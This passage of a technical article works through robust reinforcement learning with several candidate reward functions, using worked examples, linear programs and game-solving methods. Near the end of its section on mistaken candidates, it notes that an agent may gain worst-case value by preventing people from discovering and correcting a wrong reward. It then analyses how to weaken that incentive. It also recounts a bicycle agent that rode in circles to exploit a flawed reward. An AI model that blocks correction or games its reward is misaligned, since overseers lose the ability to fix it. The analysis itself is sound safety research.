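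Goerigk also calculated such floors for random problems, with 1,000 problems of each size. When the task was to choose 3 of 10 items under 2 scenarios, the best worst-case cost averaged 97 and equal weights gave a floor of 83. With 100 scenarios, the figures were 235 and 141. Choosing the weights with a small linear program raised the floor from 141 to 195. No weights could have closed the gap entirely, because a mixture bounds what a decision-maker can achieve by randomising, which these problems didn't allow.

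### Ten small problems

Only one experiment measures the rule directly against the minimax value. It appears in an appendix to Eysenbach and Levine's 2019 paper and again in the later version. The experiment used ten 5-armed bandits, which are problems with one state and five actions. Each bandit had five candidate reward functions, with rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Eysenbach and Levine added constants to make all rewards positive and divided each method's worst-case value by the optimum, so a perfect score was 1. They took the optimum from fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly responds to the other's past choices.

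| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Entropy-based method | 0.91 |
| Choosing each action with equal probability | 0.60 |
| Pointwise-minimum rule | 0.56 |

So the rule missed almost half of the available value, and did slightly worse than ignoring the rewards altogether.

The comparison with random choice should carry little weight. Ten problems are too few to settle a difference of 0.04, and a calculation gives the opposite order before any constants are added. For 25 independent rewards from this distribution, the minimax value is 0 on average, by symmetry between the two players. The average worst-case value is about −0.41 for the rule and about −0.52 for random choice, so the rule loses a lot, but slightly less than random choice.

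The scores also depend on the constants added to the rewards. If every reward in a problem rises by the same amount, just enough to make the lowest one positive, the rule should score roughly 0.8 and random choice roughly 0.7. Adding 100 to every reward would bring both scores above 0.99. The published scores are lower than this calculation predicts, perhaps because each reward function received its own constant. This is consistent with the paper's description of adding a constant "for each reward function". Separate constants would change the minimax problem and could change the action the rule picks.

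The experiment is therefore good evidence that the rule can lose a large share of the minimax value on problems nobody designed to make it fail. The 0.56 figure means little outside those ten problems.

### The entropy-based method

The method that scored 0.91 is the one from earlier that optimises a single reward function, $r^*$, plus a bonus for the policy's entropy. The entropy is $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$, which is 0 for a policy that always takes the same action and $\log 5 \approx 1.6$ for an equal choice among five. For one decision, the method solves

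$$\max_{r^*,\,\pi} \; \sum_a \pi(a)\, r^*(a) + H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a e^{\,r^*(a) - r_i(a)} \le 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Eysenbach and Levine alternate between two steps. One step fixes the policy and finds the best $r^*$, which is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. The other fixes $r^*$ and finds the best policy, which takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{r^*(a)}$.

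The constraint makes the objective a lower bound on the policy's return under every candidate. To see this, subtract the return under $r_i$ from the objective and collect the terms:

$$\sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{e^{\,r^*(a) - r_i(a)}}{\pi(a)} \;\le\; \log \sum_a e^{\,r^*(a) - r_i(a)} \;\le\; 0.$$

The first inequality holds because an average of logarithms is never above the logarithm of the average, and the second is the constraint.

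The objective is only a lower bound because it guards against more reward functions than the candidates. Eysenbach and Levine show that a policy's return plus its entropy bonus equals its lowest return over a set of reward functions around $r^*$. The constraint ensures that this set contains all the candidates, but it also contains many other functions, so the best policy for the whole set need not be the best one for the candidates. Setting $r^*$ to the logarithm of the minimax policy's own probabilities always leads to the minimax policy, but doing so requires already knowing that policy.

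For a single decision, putting the best policy for $r^*$ back into the objective leaves a simpler problem. The method chooses the policy that maximises

$$\min_i \Big[-\log \sum_a \pi(a)\, e^{-r_i(a)}\Big].$$

The quantity in brackets is never above the policy's expected reward under $r_i$, and it falls further below when the rewards of the chosen actions vary more. In the A, B, C problem, it is 3 for C and only 0.69 for the coin toss, so the method chooses C, as the rule does. Dividing all the rewards by 10 makes it 0.30 for C and 0.38 for the coin toss, so the method finds the minimax policy. This division changes only the scale of the rewards, and it has the same effect as multiplying the weight on the entropy bonus by 10.

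With very large rewards, the method behaves like the pointwise-minimum rule, and with very small ones it approaches the minimax policy. The rewards in the experiment had a standard deviation of 1, and at that scale the bonus matters a good deal. The method might have scored much lower if the rewards had been ten times larger. For a single decision, it can't do worse than the rule if it finds the best $r^*$, because always taking the rule's action is one of the policies it searches over, and that policy's score equals the action's lowest reward.

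The advantage is less reliable over several steps. The constraint applies to each state separately, so the method has the same problem as taking a minimum in every state. In the earlier example where Monday offers only A and C, and Tuesday only B and C, the method wrongly takes C on both days, however the rewards are scaled.

### Evidence from later comparisons

The later version of Eysenbach and Levine's paper adds a test over many steps, on four simulated control tasks. Learning with an entropy bonus gave a higher worst-case reward than both a standard algorithm and fictitious play. The worst case came from the set of reward functions that the bonus protects against in theory, which favours the method. The test did not include the pointwise-minimum rule.

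The multi-step experiments described earlier do not measure how much the rule loses when the candidate reward functions are known. Gadot and colleagues left the rule out of their comparison, and the preliminary test in *Inverse Reward Design* used an incomplete sample of reward functions.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) compares taking the worst case for each action with taking it for the whole policy when training language models. In this one-step problem, the model receives a prompt, gives a response and gets a score from a learned reward function. Earlier methods lower each response's score according to how uncertain that score is. The paper instead takes the worst case over the whole policy, so its penalty depends on the average of the responses' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them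 inside the reward model. Uncertainties that point in opposite directions for two responses can then cancel, as the two 10s do in the coin toss between A and B. The paper proves that this objective is less conservative than penalising each response separately, but it doesn't show how much worst-case value is lost by using the more cautious one.

No published experiment appears to measure the rule's loss against the true minimax value over more than one step. Repeating a one-step problem can give a rough idea of the scale. If the A, B, C choice recurs forever with $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is ten times the one-step loss, and the ratio is still 60%.

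## How does the way rewards are written change the answer?

Two reward functions can contain quite different numbers and still rank every policy in the same order. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, build on a theorem about when this happens. In a given decision process, it happens exactly when some combination of three changes turns one function into the other. The first change multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Another moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the average. The last is potential-based shaping, which moves reward from one time to another. (With discounting, adding a constant to every reward is a simple case of shaping.)

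None of these changes affects which policy is best under a single reward function, but when there are several candidates, rewriting just one can change which is lowest and therefore which policy is chosen.

### Zero points and scales

Suppose that someone adds 4 to every reward of the second function in the A, B, C problem.

| Action | First reward function | Second reward function, plus 4 | Lowest |
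|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 3 |

The second function still ranks B above C and C above A, by the same margins. But the rule now selects A instead of C, with a worst-case value of 4. The minimax policy also changes, from choosing A and B equally often to choosing A 70% of the time and B 30%, which earns 7 under both functions. No policy can guarantee more than 7, because the average of the two functions is 7 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C.

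Adding a constant $k$ to the second function's rewards moves both methods towards A, which the first function rewards most. The minimax policy shifts gradually, taking A with probability $0.5 + k/20$. The rule stays with C until $k$ reaches 3 and then jumps to A. Once $k$ is 10 or more, the first function is lowest everywhere, so the second has no effect on either method.

Rescaling a reward function can also change the answer. Doubling the original second function makes the minimax policy take A two-thirds of the time, because it can take B less often and earn the same return from it. The rule still takes C, since doubling a 0 leaves it at 0. In the table above, though, halving the second function lowers A's score from 4 to 2, so the rule takes C again, and the minimax policy's share of A falls from 70% to 47%.

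Eysenbach and Levine prove that multiplying every candidate by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves the minimax policy unchanged. The pointwise-minimum policy doesn't change either, because $m$ is multiplied and shifted in the same way. Their proof assumes that every run has the same length. If a policy can end a run early, a constant added at each step is a bonus for staying longer, and it can change the best policy even for a single reward function.

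Zero points don't affect which policy maximises the average return over the candidates, because adding 4 to one candidate raises every policy's average by the same amount. They also don't affect which policy minimises the largest regret, because the constant cancels when the policy's return is subtracted from the best possible return. Both approaches still depend on the scale of each candidate.

### Choosing a zero point

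Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write in the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* that "rewards need a reference point". They consider two actions whose rewards depend on features with uncertain weights. If the designer shifts the features so that they are all zero for the second action, every candidate reward function gives that action a reward of 0. This makes the second action the default for a worst-case planner, which takes the first only if every candidate prefers it.

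An obvious default is the status quo, or what would happen if the decision-maker did nothing. If we subtract the status quo's return under each candidate from every policy's return under that candidate, doing nothing has a return of 0 under all of them. The minimax policy is then at least as good as the status quo whichever candidate is right, which appeals to anyone whose main aim is to avoid making things worse.

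The answer still depends on what the status quo happens to be. In the A, B, C problem, the preferences are identical in every row of this table, and the numbers in brackets are worst-case changes from the status quo:

| Status quo | Rule | Minimax policy |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | A (0) | A (0) |
| Always B | B (0) | B (0) |
| Always C | C (0) | Fair coin between A and B (+2) |
| Fair coin between A and B | C (−2) | Fair coin between A and B (0) |

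In the last row, the rule picks C even though the status quo is better under both functions. Subtracting 5 from every reward gives A and B a lowest reward of −5 each and C a lowest reward of −2, so the rule prefers C. This can't happen if the status quo is a single action. That action has a reward of 0 under every candidate, so the best return under $m$ is at least 0, and the rule's policy earns at least that return whichever candidate is right.

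A status-quo zero point has other difficulties. If one candidate is the exact negative of another, every gain under one is a loss under the other, so no policy can beat doing nothing. The decision-maker also has to predict what would happen without them, including what other people would do. And the guarantee holds only on average, given what the decision-maker knows. Suppose a policy gains 3 under the first function and loses 1 under the second in one possible world, and these results are swapped in another, equally likely world. The policy gains 1 on average under both functions, but an observer who knows which world is real can see that it makes things worse under one function.

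The minimax policy can also devote most of the effort to a candidate whose return is hard to raise. Suppose a decision-maker has 10 hours to divide between two tasks. Each hour on the first task adds 1 to the return under the first candidate, and each hour on the second adds $0.1$ to the return under the second candidate. The minimax policy spends about $9.1$ hours on the second task, which makes both returns about $0.91$.

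One possible remedy is a soft minimum, such as

$$S_k(\pi) = -\frac1k \log\left(\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n e^{-k J(\pi, r_i)}\right),$$

which is close to the average return when $k$ is small and close to the lowest return when $k$ is large. With $k = 1$, the best plan spends 3 hours on the first task and 7 on the second, for returns of $3.0$ and $0.7$. It gives up about $0.2$ in the worst case and gains about $2.1$ under the other candidate. It doesn't make the zero points irrelevant, however. At $k = 1$, adding 4 to one candidate divides that candidate's term in the sum by about 55.

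Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points in their preliminary comparison of planners. The first gives the starting state a reward of 0, which makes the robot stay put when it is very uncertain. The second gives a reward of 0 to the average features seen in training, and the third compares each route with the other routes available. The training average did best, which they attribute to the training and test maps being similar. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

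### When the reward is paid

Designers often add rewards for progress to help a program learn to reach a distant goal, but careless additions change the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls an experiment in which researchers rewarded a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

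Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add such rewards safely. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The penalty for riding away from the goal now equals the reward for riding back, so the agent gains nothing by riding in circles. Ng and colleagues proved that adding rewards of this kind never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that no other kind has this guarantee unless the designer knows more about the decision process.

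The proof rests on a cancellation. Each state's potential enters the total when the process arrives there and leaves it, with the same discount, when the process moves on. Only the potential of the starting state remains:

$$J(\pi, r') = J(\pi, r) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues state this for every policy, not just optimal ones, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Klassen notes that without discounting, the final state must have a potential of 0.

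If the starting potential is 0, shaping one candidate changes no policy's return, so the minimax policy stays the same. Any other starting potential moves that candidate's zero point, with the effects described above. The pointwise-minimum rule has another weakness because it compares the candidates at each step, before the potentials cancel.

Suppose two candidate reward functions agree that path P gives rewards of 0 and then 5, and path Q gives rewards of 0 and then 4, without discounting. Suppose we then shape the second candidate with a potential of 10 halfway along P and 0 everywhere else.

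| Path | First candidate | Second candidate, shaped | Pointwise minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, then 5 | 10, then −5 | 0, then −5 |
| Q | 0, then 4 | 0, then 4 | 0, then 4 |

P still has a total of 5 under both candidates, and the minimax policy takes it. The rule scores P at −5 and Q at 4, so it takes Q. Both candidates give each path the same total and differ only in when P's reward arrives. With a potential of $\phi$ instead of 10, the rule scores P at $5 - |\phi|$, so it wrongly takes Q whenever the potential is above 1 or below −1.

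The same calculation works in general. Let two candidates $r$ and $r'$ differ only by shaping, with a starting potential of 0, and let $F(s,a)$ be the average amount that shaping adds when the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The additions sum to zero over a whole run, so the negative ones make up half of the total movement, and

$$J(\pi, m) = J(\pi, r) - \frac12 \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\,|F(s,a)|.$$

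The rule therefore deducts half of all the rises and falls in potential along the way, although these do not indicate how good a policy is.

Shaping doesn't always make the rule produce a bad policy. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, as Klassen describes it, each step on a grid gives a reward of −1, and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by $0.8$. Trying to move towards the goal raises this potential by about 1 on average, so the shaped reward is about 0, while trying to move away gives about −2. If the shaped and unshaped functions are the two candidates, the lowest reward is −1 for trying to move towards the goal and about −2 for trying to move away. An agent following the rule still heads for the goal, because shaping never lowers a reward along the best route.

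### Rewards inferred from behaviour

A designer who writes out all the candidates can pay their rewards on the same schedule. Data give no such control. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out what remains undetermined even with unlimited data, for several kinds of evidence. For the three features that matter here, their theorems imply the following:

| Evidence | Zero point | Scale | Timing |
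|---|---|---|---|
| Exact total reward of complete runs | Known | Known | Unknown |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Unknown | Known | Unknown |
| Choices between lotteries over complete runs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Noisily optimal behaviour | Unknown | Known | Unknown |
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of runs | Known | Known | Known |

"Noisy" means that people make mistakes according to a known formula and are less likely to make mistakes that lose more reward. Noise helps here because how often people make a mistake shows how much reward it loses, which fixes the scale of the rewards. Real mistakes may follow some other pattern, which would make this information unreliable. Behaviour that is always optimal leaves even more about the rewards undetermined than noisy behaviour does.

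In the first row, the minimax policy is safe and the rule is not. Even someone who knew the exact total reward of every possible run could have two candidates like those for P and Q.

Skalse and colleagues find this ambiguity harmless for most uses, because a learner that optimises any one of the shaped versions in the same environment gets a policy that is optimal for the true reward function. The ambiguity is not harmless under the pointwise-minimum rule. Two learning methods that reach the same conclusion from the same data can return functions with different potentials, and the rule treats that difference as real uncertainty.

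If every shaped version is added to the set of candidates, the potentials can be arbitrarily large, so there is no lowest reward and the rule has no answer. Limiting the potentials restores an answer but biases it against longer routes. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1 in a single step, another gives a total of 5 over two steps, and the potential at the halfway state can be anything from −3 to 3. The rule takes the lowest reward at each step separately, so it subtracts 3 from both steps of the longer route, scores that route at −1, and chooses the shorter one.

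Better data probably won't solve this problem. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the ambiguity of inferred rewards can't realistically be eliminated, except perhaps in very narrow domains, although combining evidence from several environments can reduce it.

### Putting the candidates in a standard form

A better repair is to remove the shaping before taking the minimum. *STARC* gives a formula for this. Choose any reference policy $\pi_0$, let $V_i(s)$ be its return from state $s$ under candidate $r_i$, and replace the candidate with

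$$c_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\,r_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\,\big] - V_i(s).$$

This is the gain from taking action $a$ once before following the reference policy, compared with following it from the start. All shaped versions of a function have the same standard form. Averaging over next states also removes the second of the three changes, which can make the rule give a misleading result, as in the example of the door leading to two rooms.

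In the example with P and Q, if the reference policy always takes Q, the first step along P has a reward of 1 under both candidates and every other step has a reward of 0, so the rule takes P. The formula also fixes the earlier problem with two rooms in a row and no choices, where the candidates differ only in timing. The standard form there is 0 everywhere, and adding back the reference policy's return of 1 gives the correct promised value of 1.

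If the reference policy is the status quo, the formula also sets the zero point, because a policy's return in standard form is its improvement on the status quo. The earlier guarantee then extends to many steps. As long as the status quo never randomises, the rule's policy is at least as good as the status quo under every candidate. But when the candidates really disagree, the choice of reference policy can still determine the answer, as it did in the A, B, C problem. Scale must be chosen separately, since Skalse and colleagues divide the standard form by a measure of its overall size, and different measures give different scales.

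Learned reward functions also differ in ways that no standard form removes. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) tested several methods of standardising rewards on a 20-by-20 grid by comparing a reward function with a shaped copy that contained random noise. Standardising helped when the noise was small, but with enough noise it was no better than comparing the raw rewards. The experiment measured distances between reward functions, not the quality of policies, but the same noise would also affect the pointwise minimum.

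### One mistaken candidate

Some candidate rewards are wrong. Skalse and Abate point out that the usual models of behaviour describe people inaccurately, for instance by assuming that they discount the future at a constant rate. They also point out that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards.

Suppose a traveller earns 10 by taking a bridge and 6 by taking a ford. Of 100 candidates, 99 have this right. The last one agrees with them except for an extra −100 on the bridge, which makes the bridge's total −90. Under both the rule and the minimax policy, the traveller takes the ford and earns 6 instead of 10. Adding more correct candidates wouldn't help, because an extra candidate can never raise a minimum. The average over the 100 candidates is 9 for the bridge and 6 for the ford, so a traveller who maximised the average would take the bridge.

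The two methods can choose different routes if the mistaken candidate gives a larger reward elsewhere. Suppose it also gives an extra 110 on the far bank, so that its total for the bridge route is 20. The minimax policy now takes the bridge, because the route's lowest total is 10, under the correct candidate. The pointwise-minimum rule combines the mistaken −100 on the bridge with the ordinary reward on the far bank, so it still scores the route at −90 and takes the ford.

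The rule and the minimax policy also differ when there are ten bridges that each earn 10, and each of ten candidates mistakenly gives −20 to a different bridge. The rule takes the ford for 6, just as it takes the safe option when ten warehouses flood under different forecasts, although choosing a bridge at random earns an average of 7 under every candidate.

A mistake in the zero point can be worse than a mistake in one state. Suppose a third candidate in the A, B, C problem gives −90 to A, −91 to B and −92 to C. It is lowest everywhere, so both methods ignore the other two candidates and always take A, even though A beats B by only one point under the third. If C is the status quo and every candidate is shifted to give it a reward of 0, the third candidate gives 2, 1 and 0, and the minimax policy returns to a mix of about 55% A and 45% B. The same shift doesn't help with the bridge, which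 still has a return of −96 under the mistaken candidate when the ford is the status quo.

If people are likely to discover that a candidate reward function is mistaken and stop acting on it, the expected return under that function falls, so preventing the discovery may raise the worst-case value. Counting the expected correction as part of the status quo weakens this incentive. Allowing the correction then has a return of 0, while preventing it makes the return under the correct function negative, unless the same policy brings some other gain. This protection works only if the correct function is among the candidates.

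## How is the true minimax policy computed?

Once the candidates are settled, with their zero points, scales and timing, one linear program is enough to compute the minimax policy if the list of candidates is finite and the transition probabilities are known. A linear program maximises a linear function under linear constraints, and standard software can solve it.

### A linear program over visit frequencies

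Grand-Clément takes the visit frequencies $\mu(s,a)$ as the variables and adds one more number, $t$. With $p_0(s)$ for the probability of starting in state $s$, the program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise } \; & t \\
\text{subject to } \; & t \le \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) \quad \text{for every candidate } i, \\
& \sum_a \mu(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, \mu(s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s, \\
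& \mu(s,a) \ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The inequalities keep $t$ at or below the return under every candidate, so the largest possible $t$ is the minimax value. The equations make each state's total frequency equal to the chance of starting there plus the discounted frequency of arriving there. Only frequencies produced by a policy satisfy these equations. As before, dividing each state-action frequency by its state's total recovers the policy.

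With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 candidates, the program has 401 variables, 100 equations and 10 upper limits on $t$. With only one upper limit, it solves an ordinary decision problem.

For the A, B, C problem, the program is to maximise $t$ subject to

$$t \le 10p_A + 3p_C, \qquad t \le 10p_B + 3p_C, \qquad p_A + p_B + p_C = 1,$$

with no negative probabilities. The solution is $p_A = p_B = 1/2$, $p_C = 0$ and $t = 5$, which is the coin toss. A solver also reports a price for each limit, meaning the rate at which $t$ would rise if that limit were looser. Both prices are $1/2$ here, and together they are the least favourable mixture. They also explain an earlier result: adding 4 to every reward of the second function raised the minimax value by 2, from 5 to 7.

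The program also handles the two-day problem that defeated the minimum in every state, where Monday offers only A and C and Tuesday only B and C. If $x$ is the probability of A on Monday and $y$ the probability of B on Tuesday, the limits are

$$t \le 6 + 7x - 3y, \qquad t \le 6 - 3x + 7y.$$

Both right-hand sides equal 10 at $x = y = 1$, and their average never exceeds 10, so the program finds the plan A followed by B.

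None of this requires a rectangular set. Grand-Clément stresses that uncertain rewards are much easier to handle in this respect than uncertain transitions, because the return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 and then repeats with probability $p$, and otherwise the process ends. The return is $1/(1-\gamma p)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is 1 for $p = 0$ and 10 for $p = 1$, but only 1.8 for $p = 1/2$. Planners who face uncertain transitions therefore usually assume that the uncertainty is independent across states. Even that assumption may not be enough if rewards are also uncertain and depend on the next state, because Grand-Clément proves that finding the worst-case value of a single given policy is then NP-hard.

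The set of reward functions can also be infinite. If linear inequalities define the set, a standard conversion still gives a linear program, and other convex sets often give a convex program. The main limit is size, because the program has a variable for each state-action pair and is too large to write down when the states are images and the policy is a neural network. The methods for such problems all repeatedly call an ordinary solver that handles a single reward function.

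### A method that goes round in circles

The obvious way to use an ordinary solver is to find the candidate under which the current policy does worst, optimise for that candidate, and repeat. Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions*, show how this fails. Their example has one decision and 21 actions, or arms, at positions 0 to 20. The goal is at position 0 or at any position from 11 to 20, and each possible goal $g$ gives a candidate

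$$r_g(a) = -(g-a)^2.$$

If the policy picks arm 0, the worst candidate is the one with its goal at 20. The policy then moves to arm 20, but now the worst candidate is the one with its goal at 0, so the policy moves back. It alternates between the two ends forever, with a worst-case value of −400 each time. Averaging the two policies afterwards doesn't fix the method, because a policy that picks each end half the time still has a worst-case value of −200.

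The pointwise-minimum rule solves this problem in one pass. The farthest goal from any arm is either 0 or 20, so

$$m(a) = -\max\{a^2,\ (20-a)^2\},$$

which is highest at $a = 10$, where it is −100. The earlier test confirms that arm 10 is minimax even if the policy may randomise. Its lowest return occurs under goals 0 and 20, and the equal mixture of those two gives $-100 - (a-10)^2$, which arm 10 maximises. As with the dial, the candidates curve downwards and there is an action in the middle.

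Eysenbach and colleagues call the minimax choice arm 11, which is position 10 if their arm numbering starts at 1. They also give arm 16 as the best choice on average when all eleven goals are equally likely. Under the rewards they state, however, the best choice on average is arm 15 (position 14), because the mean goal is $155/11 \approx 14.1$. Position 14 has an average reward of −27.4, against −44.1 for position 10, but its worst case is −196.

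### Fictitious play

Eysenbach and colleagues use fictitious play. In every round, the policy player solves an ordinary problem for the average of all reward functions chosen so far, and the reward player picks the candidate reward function that is worst for the average of all policies so far.

From arm 0, the reward player again picks goal 20 and the policy player moves to arm 20. But the average policy is now half arm 0 and half arm 20, and goals 0 and 20 are equally bad for it. If the reward player picks goal 0, the average goal is 10, and the policy player moves to arm 10. Later choices fall on either side of 10, but each one's share of the average shrinks toward zero.

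Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that both averages converge to a solution in any finite zero-sum game, but the known guarantees on speed are weak. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of deterministic strategies, and for a neural network every possible setting of its parameters counts as a separate strategy. Solving a full learning problem in every round would also be slow, so they train one network that takes the current mixture of reward functions as input, and update it a little at a time.

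One test used a simulated point that had to cross a plane to a goal, past nine zones. Each candidate rewarded progress towards the goal and added or subtracted 10 in one of the zones. The method quickly reached the best worst-case return, while the naive adversary kept cycling, as it had with the arms. On a second task, with a car that was harder to steer, neither method succeeded.

In the point's task, the minimax policy can be found without solving a game, as long as some route avoids every zone. For each zone, the candidate that adds 10 and the one that subtracts 10 average out to the progress reward alone, so no policy can guarantee more than the maximum progress reward. The pointwise minimum subtracts 10 in all nine zones. Without discounting, a policy that is optimal for it goes around the zones and earns exactly that maximum under every candidate, so it is a minimax policy.

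### The best-response trap

Fictitious play produces two averages, one of policies and one of reward functions. Eysenbach and colleagues keep the average reward function, train an optimal policy for it, and return that policy. This works for the 21 arms because arm 10 is the only best response to the equal mixture of goals 0 and 20.

Optimising against the least favourable mixture can fail badly in the A, B, C problem, as it would in the earlier two-action example. Always taking A is a best response to that mixture, with a return of 5, but its worst-case value is 0. A solver that looks for one optimal policy will usually return A or B, not the coin toss. Someone who solves the whole game and then uses that policy is guaranteed only 0, when the pointwise-minimum rule would have guaranteed 3.

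The theorem that Eysenbach and colleagues rely on excludes such policies because it includes the same condition on the lowest return as Wald's test. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) warn that a deterministic policy optimal for a fixed mixture is only a best response, not a solution to the minimax problem.

The final policy is the average of the policies from all the rounds. The decision-maker can carry it out by drawing one of them at random at the start and following it throughout. To get a policy that randomises state by state, the decision-maker has to average the state-action visit frequencies, not the action probabilities. Suppose one policy visits a state with frequency 1 and takes A there, while another visits it with frequency 0.1 and takes B. The averaged policy should take A in that state 91% of the time. Averaging the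 action probabilities would give 50%, and the policy's returns would no longer match those of the random draw.

### Multiplicative weights

In fictitious play, the reward player always responds fully to the average. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, have the reward player move more gradually. They designed their method to learn from an expert's behaviour, but it also covers the case with no expert, which is the minimax problem. They assume the correct reward is a weighted average of $k$ known features, so each feature acts as a candidate reward.

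All candidates start with equal weight. In each round, the method solves one ordinary problem for the current mixture of candidates and calculates the resulting policy's return under each candidate. It then multiplies each candidate's weight by a factor that decreases as that return increases, which shifts weight towards the candidates under which the policy's return was lower. In the A, B, C problem, taking A lowers the weight of the first function, so the next policy takes B. After $T$ rounds, the method returns the equal mixture of all $T$ policies.

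Syed and Schapire prove a bound on the number of rounds. If the features lie between −1 and 1 and the solver is exact, the worst-case value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible when

$$T \ge \frac{81 \ln k}{2\,\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For an error of 0.1 per step, this is about 9,300 rounds with 10 candidates and 18,700 with 100. The number of candidates matters little, but an error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. These counts are enough even for the worst possible problem, and a real problem may need far fewer.

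They remark that if someone wants a single policy instead of a mixture, at least one of the policies in the mixture must meet the guarantee. This is another form of the best-response trap. Either A or B earns at least 5 under the correct function, but the decision-maker doesn't know which function is correct, and so can't tell which policy that is.

Syed and Schapire tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway with three features. The collision feature was 0 during a collision and 1/2 otherwise, the off-road feature was 0 off the road and 1/2 otherwise, and the speed feature was 1/2, 3/4 or 1. Without an expert, the method produced a driver that kept to medium speed and never crashed or left the road. They describe this as the best policy for the worst case, but under the stated feature values it is one of several. Any driver who avoids collisions and stays on the road earns 1/2 per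 step on each safety feature and at least 1/2 on speed, so driving slowly has the same worst-case value. The pointwise minimum is also 1/2 per step for every safe driver, so the rule gives a minimax policy here too, but it does not favour medium speed over slow.

### The double-oracle method

In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) studied a robot that has to cross a room while an opponent watches through hidden sensors. Each possible sensor placement gives a cost function, with high costs where the sensors can see. The robot knows which placements are possible but can't tell when a sensor sees it.

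The method keeps a short list of policies and a short list of reward functions. In each round, it uses a linear program to solve the small game between the two lists exactly. It then searches beyond the lists for the best policy against the reward player's mixture and the worst reward function for the policy player's mixture, and adds both to the lists. These two searches, called "oracles", also give upper and lower bounds on the minimax value, so the user can stop when the gap between them is small enough.

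In the A, B, C problem, suppose the lists start with C and the first reward function:

| Round | Policies | Reward functions | Solution of the small game | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | First | C | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | C, A | First, second | C | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | C, A, B | First, second | Coin toss between A and B | 5 | 5 |

In round 1, the best response to the first function is A, which earns 10. In round 2, the solver can put a weight of 0.3 on the first function, and the best response to that mixture is B, which earns 7.

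The last small game gives the probabilities for mixing the policies on the list, so there is no need to average over the rounds. McMahan and colleagues prove that the method always ends at a solution, because there are only finitely many policies and reward functions to add. It can add them all before it ends, as it did here. In some games with hidden information, the number of rounds grows exponentially.

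The robot problem needed far fewer rounds. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells, with 16 directions of movement and 92 possible sensor placements, the method took 30 rounds and 18.3 seconds. The full linear program took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran low on memory. On the smallest grid, the method took 1.9 seconds and the linear program took 56.8. Most of the time saved came from using Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast method for finding shortest paths, to do the planning once the costs were fixed.

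*Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning Games* (2022) extends the approach to general planning tasks with a finite set of cost functions, again using an ordinary cost-optimal planner for the inner step.

### Candidates that nobody can list

The set that Huang and colleagues infer from an expert's behaviour is harder to handle because it may have exponentially many corners. A method that keeps a weight for every corner would then take exponential time in a single round. They prove that a slow but exact method solves the problem in polynomial time, given an efficient solver for ordinary decision problems. In practice they use "follow the perturbed leader", a relative of fictitious play.

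The policy player adds up all the past reward functions, adds a small random reward to each feature, and finds the best policy for the total. The reward player does the same with the past policies, searching the consistent set for the worst reward function. The random additions keep both players unpredictable. The result is the average of the policies, and with high probability its error is at most a constant times $k^2/\sqrt{T}$ for $k$ features and $T$ rounds.

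In the tests, an expert first crossed a 10-by-10 grid with four kinds of terrain. The learner then had to cross a 50-by-50 grid that included a fifth kind, which the expert had never encountered. The minimax policy avoided the new terrain completely, while a policy based on a guessed reward for that terrain often crossed it. When moves went in a random direction 10% of the time, the minimax policy stayed farther from the new terrain and entered it only occasionally.

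A second task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, with an unfamiliar block on each side of the centre. One expert had learned to avoid the left block in a setting without the right one. A learner given only this expert's example avoided both blocks. After it also received an example from a second expert, who moved freely past the right block, it used the right side too.

In a timing test with 25 features, the method appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took 3,324 seconds on a desktop computer. The theorem can't explain convergence this early, because $k^2/\sqrt{T}$ is still about 35 at that point, and it must then be multiplied by a constant of at least 6.

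### Between the average and the worst case

A program that learns its reward function from data also can't list every candidate, since many functions fit the data equally well. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) train many neural networks on the same rewards, each from a different random start. The networks' outputs match on familiar inputs and tend to differ on new ones.

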